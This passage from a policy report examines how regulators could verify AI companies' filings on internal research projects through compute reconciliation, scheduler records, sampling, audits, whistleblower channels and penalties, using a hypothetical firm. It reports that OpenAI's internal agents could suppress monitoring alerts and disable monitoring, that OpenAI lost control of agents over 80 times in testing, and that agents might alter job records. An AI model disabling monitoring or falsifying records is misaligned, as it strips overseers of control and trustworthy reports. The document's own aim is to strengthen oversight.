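| Monitoring design, known weaknesses and chip locations | Confidential | Could help a thief or saboteur |

Publishing the compute bands immediately is the most debatable choice. If a competitor learned that Acme spent 20% to 30% of its compute on automating research, it might increase its own share, as Charnock and colleagues fear. But without some measure of a project's size, the public couldn't tell a side project from the company's main effort. A legislator who thought the race was highly decisive could delay the bands by six months too.

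The delays before results and compute figures become public should each run from the date of filing. If a delay lasted until the product's release, as it effectively does for some unapproved medical devices on ClinicalTrials.gov, Acme could keep the figures for its internal agent secret as long as it didn't sell the agent.

Under these rules, the entry Acme published in July would describe the agent's aim, the length of its tasks, the decisions people still make and a compute band of 10% to 20%. The agent's 34% score would appear the following January. The score had risen by 13 percentage points in the quarter before Acme filed. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 60% by the time competitors saw the 34% figure.

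## Checking the filings

A regulator could start checking a filing by comparing the compute a company reports with the compute its chips could have supplied. At 40% utilisation, Acme's 200,000 research chips could have performed about 6.2×10²⁶ FLOP in the quarter. Its entries add up to 6.0×10²⁶, which leaves about 4% unexplained.

### Reconciling the totals

Most of a 4% gap is probably estimation error. But the gap comes to about 2.2×10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so a large project could fit inside it. Its size also depends heavily on the assumed utilisation:

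| Assumed utilisation | What the chips could have done (×10²⁶ FLOP) | Difference from Acme's 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 | 1.3 less than Acme reported |
| 40% | 6.2 | 0.2 more |
| 50% | 7.8 | 1.8 more |

At 50% utilisation, the unexplained compute would be enough to repeat the research agent's post-training almost three times. A company with something to hide could therefore claim low utilisation, and a regulator who knew only the number of chips couldn't contradict it.

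Reconciling chip-hours avoids this problem. Acme's research chips were available for 432 million chip-hours. If its entries account for 410 million, then regardless of utilisation, the other 22 million must be idle time, repairs or unreported work. Acme should have maintenance records for the idle time and repairs.

The check has to cover all the company's chips, including those that serve customers. Suppose Acme has another 100,000 chips that it says were serving customers, but 20,000 of them were running research agents. The research figures would still balance, so to find the discrepancy an auditor would have to compare the chip-hours assigned to customers with billing records of customer usage.

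Reconciliation can reveal missing compute but not mislabelled compute. If Acme reported the research agent's 0.6×10²⁶ FLOP as part of the customer assistant, its entries would still add up to 6.0×10²⁶.

### Evidence about the work itself

To find mislabelled work, a regulator needs records that show what the chips were doing and why. The table also lists evidence for checking the number of chips.

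| Evidence | What it can prove | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler records | Who ran each job, when, and on how many chips | The logs, or an auditor who can search them at the company |
| Cloud and chip invoices | How many chips the company rented or bought | The company's accounts and its suppliers' records |
| Electricity use | Whether a site ran many more chips than the company declared | Utility bills or a meter at the site |
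| Budget papers | What leadership thought it was paying for | Confidential documents from the time |
| A sample of listed projects | Whether an entry matches the code, training tasks and results | Code and data, which an auditor can inspect on the premises |
| Interviews | What staff were trying to achieve | A legal right to question staff without a manager present |

The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, probably has the most complete record, because the company relies on it to share out its chips. Staff or agents write the job labels, though, so the labels may be wrong. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Agents with similar access might also be able to alter job records,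 so a law should require a copy that neither the agents nor most staff can change.

Invoices and electricity bills are useful checks because other companies produce them. Suppose each of Acme's 300,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. Over 90 days they would use about 907 gigawatt-hours. A bill for 1,000 gigawatt-hours would suggest about 31,000 undeclared chips. A difference of a few per cent would be weak evidence, because cooling needs vary with the weather and idle chips draw less power.

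A regulator can test the labels by sampling, without reading every experiment. Suppose Acme has mislabelled the research agent's post-training, which uses 10% of Acme's research compute. If an auditor picks 30 chip-hours at random and examines the job running in each, the chance of finding at least one mislabelled job is about 96%. If Acme has mislabelled only 1% of its research compute, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditor would need about 300 picks to reach 95%.

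The auditor should sample chip-hours rather than jobs. Acme ran 3,000 small experiments, so if the agent's post-training was a single job, a random sample of 30 jobs would have only about a 1% chance of including it. The auditor must also recognise a mislabelled job. This would be easy if the job trained on 20,000 AI research tasks, but hard if it was a learning-rate test that could serve any project.

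Budget papers and interviews are better evidence of a project's aims. An auditor could ask several team members separately how leadership judges their work, then compare their answers with the filing and the slides leadership saw. Staff could coordinate their answers, but this would be difficult for a large team. If an AI agent started the work, there may be no employee who knows why it ran a particular experiment, and the auditor would have to read the agent's instructions and logs.

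### The state of verification technology

Inspectors may eventually be able to check some claims without seeing a company's code or data. Fist and colleagues describe several ways to do it:

- devices in a data centre that record signals such as power draw, from which an inspector can infer the type of work
- secure features in AI chips that report how the company is using them
- automatic re-runs of a small sample of jobs, to see whether they match what the company declared
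- a trusted AI system that reads confidential records, answers a narrow question and then has its memory wiped

None of these was mature in August 2026. Fist and colleagues estimate that "barely 50 people" worldwide were working on technical verification, and call even that figure optimistic.

Power measurements can distinguish training from inference because a large training run makes thousands of chips draw power in coordinated peaks. Fist and colleagues think this may be trivial when nobody is trying to hide anything. It is an open question whether the measurements would still work if a company disguised one kind of work as the other or tampered with the meter.

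Even an accurate power meter would only partly help to check a research register. Acme's research agents and synthetic data generation used 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, and both consist mostly of running finished models, as serving customers does. A meter could confirm the pre-training run but might not distinguish automated research from a week of heavy customer use of the assistant.

Re-running jobs would give stronger evidence. Re-running 0.1% of Acme's research would take 432,000 chip-hours a quarter, which would cost about $650,000 to $1.3 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu used. Fist and colleagues compare the method to a tax audit, which deters cheating without examining every receipt. A successful re-run shows that the declared code and data produced the declared result, but not why the company wanted that result.

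Perhaps none of these methods can verify a project's purpose. Fist and colleagues consider an agreement that would allow reinforcement learning only if it aimed to make models better aligned, and warn that compliance "may be impossible to verify in principle". A register that includes projects' aims would therefore still need documents and interviews.

They recommend that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, and industry lead a consortium to develop the technology. Access to hardware is a major bottleneck because a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. The consortium would arrange shared testbeds, partly with equipment donated by AI and cloud companies, where researchers could try to break their own designs.

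The consortium would also run prize competitions. In the most ambitious one, each team would get a cluster of less than one megawatt and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. These contests would give better evidence than tests by a system's own designers, though Fist and colleagues doubt that any contest could match a determined government. A pilot data centre would follow, to show whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost.

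A domestic register can start before this technology is ready. Fist and colleagues think the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce rules within one country today. A regulator can demand a company's logs and question its staff, whereas a foreign government usually can't. The technology matters most for international limits on AI research, which would also require intelligence agencies to look for undeclared data centres.

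### Auditors

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors won't have a list of research projects to check, because the law doesn't require one, but they could develop expertise that would be needed to check a register.

California has no audit requirement yet. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with approval criteria due in May 2027. From 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards, but it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

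A report from Governor Newsom's administration, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends compulsory checks. Licensed auditors would continuously assess large developers and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A register would need unredacted findings, because a company editing a summary could leave out a project it had mislabelled.

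Auditors have difficulty staying independent when a few companies provide most of their business. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state's report suggests that officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them.

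Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposes that developers pay auditors through a fund that the regulator runs, that no auditor get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and that auditors rotate periodically. A strict revenue limit might be hard to meet, because an auditor that worked only for five frontier developers would get at least 20% of its revenue from one of them. The group would adjust the limit to the size of the market.

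Under its blueprint, government examiners would do all the work at first because no healthy market for private auditors exists. They would always keep some of the work so that they could reproduce the private auditors' findings. This arrangement would also suit a research register, since a government without its own examiners would have trouble telling a good audit from a lenient one.

### Whistleblowers

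An employee may know that a filing is false long before an auditor samples the job that would reveal it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that these employees can sue an employer that retaliates and ask a court for an injunction.

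SB 53 also requires an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. According to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, the employer must give the person who made a report monthly updates and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors, except any whom the report implicates. The board could therefore learn of a false filing even if management had approved it.

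But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At Acme, the engineers who schedule jobs, the finance staff who approve the spending and the researchers on the team would be most likely to notice a mislabelled project, and many of them would have no such responsibility. The state's November report proposes extending protection to contractors and former employees. The rules for a register should also protect anyone who does the research or keeps its records.

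The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that the Commerce Department's proposed 2024 rule allow individual staff and third parties to report to the department voluntarily. A researcher who thought a project description was misleading could then say so without having to prove that the company had broken the law. Some reports would be mistaken or come from people with a grudge, but an official could use them to decide which projects to examine.

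### Penalties

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets SB 53's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case. The penalty applies to a large developer that fails to file a compliant document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own safety framework.

If Acme spends $1 billion on research compute in a quarter, a $1 million fine equals about two hours of that spending. One such fine would hardly deter a company from hiding a valuable project, although bad publicity and penalties for repeated violations would add to the deterrent. The law could instead impose a daily penalty, scaled to the company's research spending, until the company corrected its filing.

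Heavier penalties might make companies less candid. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes penalising knowingly false statements and failure to keep the required records, but protecting a company that finds and corrects its own mistakes in good faith. It would also never penalise a truthful disclosure alone, so Acme, for example, couldn't be fined merely for reporting that its agents had started training runs without human approval.

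Even with this protection, the regulator could use the disclosure to tighten Acme's reporting duties or decide that Acme had broken its safety framework. That seems right, since a company shouldn't gain immunity for dangerous conduct by reporting it. But Acme's lawyers would then have a reason to keep the description vague. The penalty for failing to keep records may therefore matter more than the promise of leniency, because a vague filing is less useful to a company if an examiner can read the records behind it.

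### California's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and there is little public evidence yet on how well companies have complied. The state's first annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints are due by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The companies' summaries of risks from internal use are confidential, so outsiders can't judge their quality or see whether officials questioned them.

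Critics had expected enforcement to be weak. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), on Stanford Law School's website, similarly concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intent".

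The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Fist and colleagues point out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that SB 53 makes only serious incidents reportable, such as deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Part of California's problem was therefore that the law didn't require the right information, which better auditing wouldn't have fixed.

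California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct. His office had subpoenaed OpenAI in October. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

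OpenAI says that every major AI company has faced this challenge and that the lawsuit singles it out. No court has ruled on the claims. But the case suggests that investigators with legal powers can obtain facts that routine public disclosures don't contain. It also gives other companies a reason to worry about what they tell the state, because OpenAI's own count is now part of the case against it.

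Ziosi and her co-authors conclude in their Carnegie report on implementing SB 53 that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. People with the right expertise are scarce, and the companies want them too. One of the report's authors has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries, and another has joined Anthropic.

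### What it would cost

The best available estimate of how much work reporting would require comes from the Commerce rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cited the department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined. The department expected at most 15 companies to file. With 15 filing, each would have spent an average of about 333 hours a year, or 83 per quarterly report. The Chamber still considered quarterly reporting unjustified and asked for annual reports.

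A research register would take longer to fill in, because the Commerce rule didn't require an entry for each project. But even at ten times the estimate, the work would take about two full-time employees at each company. Acme spends more than $1 billion a quarter on research, so the paperwork would be a trivial expense. The researchers' time in interviews and the risk of a leak would probably be larger burdens. Annual filing would save some work, but Acme could start and finish a project between reports.

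The government's costs would also be modest if it only read the filings. Fifteen companies would file 60 quarterly reports a year. If two examiners spent three weeks on each, the agency would need about eight examiners, plus engineers for the sampling and lawyers for disputes. For comparison, Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and their institute has recommended a staff of 184. Those figures cover much more than reading filings.

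The money would have to be reserved for this work, or the register could end up as neglected as NOAA's weather records. A fee on the companies that file could pay for the examiners, provided the companies had no say in how the agency spent it.

The amount of checking needed depends on what the government does with the figures. California's November report recommends requiring developers to disclose the compute they use to automate AI development. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could also cap that compute. None of the recommendations is law yet.

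A cap would make mislabelling more tempting. Suppose the limit were 25% of research compute and Acme's true share were 27%. Acme could report 22% by relabelling 5% of its research compute. An auditor who examined 30 random chip-hours would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one relabelled job. For a public report on trends, a five-point error might not matter much. To enforce the cap, the auditor would need a larger sample and a legal definition of automated research precise enough to stand up in court.
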